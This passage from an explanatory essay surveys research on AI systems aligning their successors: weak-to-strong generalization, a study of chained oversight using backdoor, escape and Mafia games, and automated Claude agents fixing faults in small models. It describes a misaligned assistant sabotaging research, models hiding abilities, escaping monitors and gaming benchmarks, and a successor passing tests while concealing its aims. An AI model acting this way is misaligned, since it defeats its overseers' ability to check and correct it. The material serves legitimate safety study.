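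Paul Christiano answered some of Yudkowsky's arguments in "Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer" (2022). He expected AIs to contribute greatly to research before they could overpower people. He also doubted that they would hide their abilities while waiting for an opportunity, because developers constantly train AIs to do impressive work, which selects against AIs that hold back. This is a reason to expect useful help from a misaligned AI, but impressive work can still contain sabotage.

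Others who favour automating alignment research point out that the first AI only has to be as good as the best human researchers. If those researchers could solve alignment given enough time, many AIs of the same quality could do it sooner. If no amount of work at that level would be enough, a plan that uses only human researchers will fail too. This is a strong case for trying, provided people can tell whether the AIs are that good and whether they are working against them.

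The same supporters would start with research that people can test by experiment, such as measuring how often a monitor finds planted sabotage. People can't safely test whether a new method will keep an AI's aims fixed after the AI surpasses humans, so they have to judge the argument for the method. Supporters hope that AIs can first run many experiments on oversight, and that the results will make people better at judging such arguments. This order is sensible if the assistant is honest, but a misaligned one could do excellent work on the experiments, where people would notice sabotage, and give bad advice only about the arguments.

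### Can a weaker model train a stronger one?

Leike's team at OpenAI tested one part of the plan in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). A small model stood in for people, and a large one for an AI that surpasses them. The researchers trained the large model on examples the small model had labelled, some of them incorrectly, to see whether the large model would copy the mistakes.

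They measured the result as a share of the gap between the two models. Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large model would be right 90% of the time if trained on correct labels. If the large model reaches 75% after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered half of the gap.

Large models usually outperformed the models that supervised them. GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when it was trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, using a method that encouraged it to keep its own confident answers. Results were much weaker for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task that alignment training depends on.

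By 2026, AI agents were working on the same problem. Anthropic reported that its agents could propose ideas, run experiments and find better ways for a weak model to supervise a strong one than human researchers had. According to *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026), human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of $18,000.

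Calculating the score in this research problem requires the correct labels, which people aligning a real successor won't have for the questions that matter most. The score also measures how often the strong model answers correctly, but a model that always does so could still have aims that its developers don't want.

### Choosing the number of steps

If smaller steps are safer but each one adds a chance of failure, there should be a best number of steps. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to find it in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play four games in which an overseer faced an opponent trying to get past it. In the first, the opponent hid a backdoor in a program and the overseer inspected the code. In the second, an AI in an imaginary company tried to escape while a monitor tried to stop it. The third was the party game Mafia, in which five villagers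 tried to identify a secret killer, and the fourth was debate, with the judge as the overseer.

Each model received separate Elo ratings, like those of chess players, for its play as an overseer and as an opponent. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A player has a 50% chance of beating an equally rated opponent and a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of beating one rated 400 points higher. In a chain, the overseer has to win at every step, so Engels and colleagues multiply the chances of winning each step.

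In a hypothetical game that favours overseers, an overseer would be rated 600 points above an equally capable opponent. Both ratings rise point for point with general capability. People want to oversee an AI that is 400 points more capable than the one they trust, and they can do this in one jump or in equal steps.

| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
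|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 76% |
| 2 | 91% | 83% |
| 4 | 95% | 80% |
| 10 | 96% | 68% |

Two steps are better than one because each overseer faces an opponent closer to its own level, but ten are worse because the small gain at each step no longer makes up for the extra steps. If the overseer has no advantage over an equally capable opponent, one step succeeds about 9% of the time and two steps about 6%, so Wentworth's complaint about long chains applies from the second step onwards. The policeman commenter is right only about games in which catching an opponent is easier than escaping an overseer.

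Engels and colleagues then applied the method to the ratings from their own games. They measured general capability by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which answers people prefer. A gap of 400 points means people would choose the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. Even with the best number of steps, the estimated chance of successful oversight across that gap was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the backdoors and 9.4% for the escape game. It fell further for stronger opponents. The debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half of the time.

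In the backdoor game, greater capability helped the attackers more than the inspectors, mostly because more capable attackers more often wrote backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of less capable models. The trend might therefore slow once nearly every backdoor works, though the backdoors in the experiment were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people.

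These percentages are poor estimates of the chance that a company will lose control of an AI. The models were role-playing, and in the escape game another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated the events and decided who had won. It tended to reuse details, and in 12% of the transcripts the person the AI was trying to manipulate was a fictional scientist called Dr Anya Sharma. The researchers also tested only single steps and used those results to calculate the results for chains. They acknowledged that in reality an error at one step could make errors at later steps more or less likely.

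Their calculation allows for the possibility that developers never reach a last link in the chain, which the example of exactly a hundred policemen leaves out. If each round of oversight has a chance p of failing permanently, the chance of still being in control falls to half after ln(1/2)/ln(1 − p) rounds. For a company with a new model every six months, that is about 69 rounds, or 34 years, if p is 1%, and fewer than seven rounds, or a little over three years, if p is 10%.

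### Claude as an alignment researcher

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that did the alignment work themselves. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten known faults in small language models. These faults included agreeing with whatever a user believes, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and saying things under pressure that the model has otherwise shown it believes are false.

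Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before it had any results, so that it couldn't change its explanation to fit them. It then trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks.

The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. They combined the benchmark scores using the geometric mean, which falls below the ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

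The agents reduced all ten faults, and the top method for each also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, models trained with these methods nearly always did better than the untrained model. Agents that aimed at only one benchmark didn't find methods that carried over like this. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already described an agent that reduced flattery, political bias and some successful attacks on a model's safety training with little human help, but Chen and colleagues covered more faults and tested the results more thoroughly.

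Anthropic reports that the agents also beat human researchers, closing 85% of the gap on deception compared with the researchers' 20%. The comparison was uneven, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not improve it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about 3 percentage points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average. That is far too small to explain a difference of 65 points, but the agents' chance to try again could explain much of it. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea did not affect their performance.

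People could check the results without judging the agents' arguments, because they had chosen the benchmarks and the computer's operating system kept the hidden data out of the agents' reach. Chen and colleagues picked this kind of research for that reason, and contrasted it with work in which a mistaken human judge could let an AI's errors through. Other checks depended on AI. A monitor read the agents' code to see whether they had copied the benchmarks or borrowed answers from a stronger model. The monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it could miss the same things as the agents, which is the problem of correlated failure again.

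The experiment is good evidence that an AI can fix faults that people already know how to measure. It is much weaker evidence about a chain of successors. In Leike's plan, the successor is more capable than the AI that aligns it, but in the experiment the AI doing the aligning was far more capable than the models it aligned. Most of those models were small enough to run on a good laptop. The agents also worked for a week on two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, but both are much weaker than Claude Opus 4.8.

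An AI researcher would probably also work in large teams, and a team can behave differently from its members. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Anthropic reports that teams of AI agents found solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those of single agents. Developers who test one copy of an AI researcher and then have a thousand copies work on its successor could therefore overestimate how safe this is.

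### A successor with something to hide

None of these experiments tests whether an AI can align a more capable successor that conceals its aims. The strong model in the 2023 study was more capable than its supervisor, but it had no reason to hide anything. The small models that Claude trained were much less capable than Claude and weren't trying to preserve their faults. In Engels and colleagues' study, the overseers' opponents did have something to hide, and some were more capable than the overseers. But they hid it on the researchers' instructions, and the overseers only had to catch them, not train them.

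In Anthropic's experiment, "deception" means making a false statement under pressure, which researchers can detect by comparing the statement with what the model says at other times. A successor with hidden aims might make no false statements during training. If it recognised the tests, it could score well on the public benchmarks, the hidden benchmark and the simulated conversations, and its predecessor would record that the training had worked.
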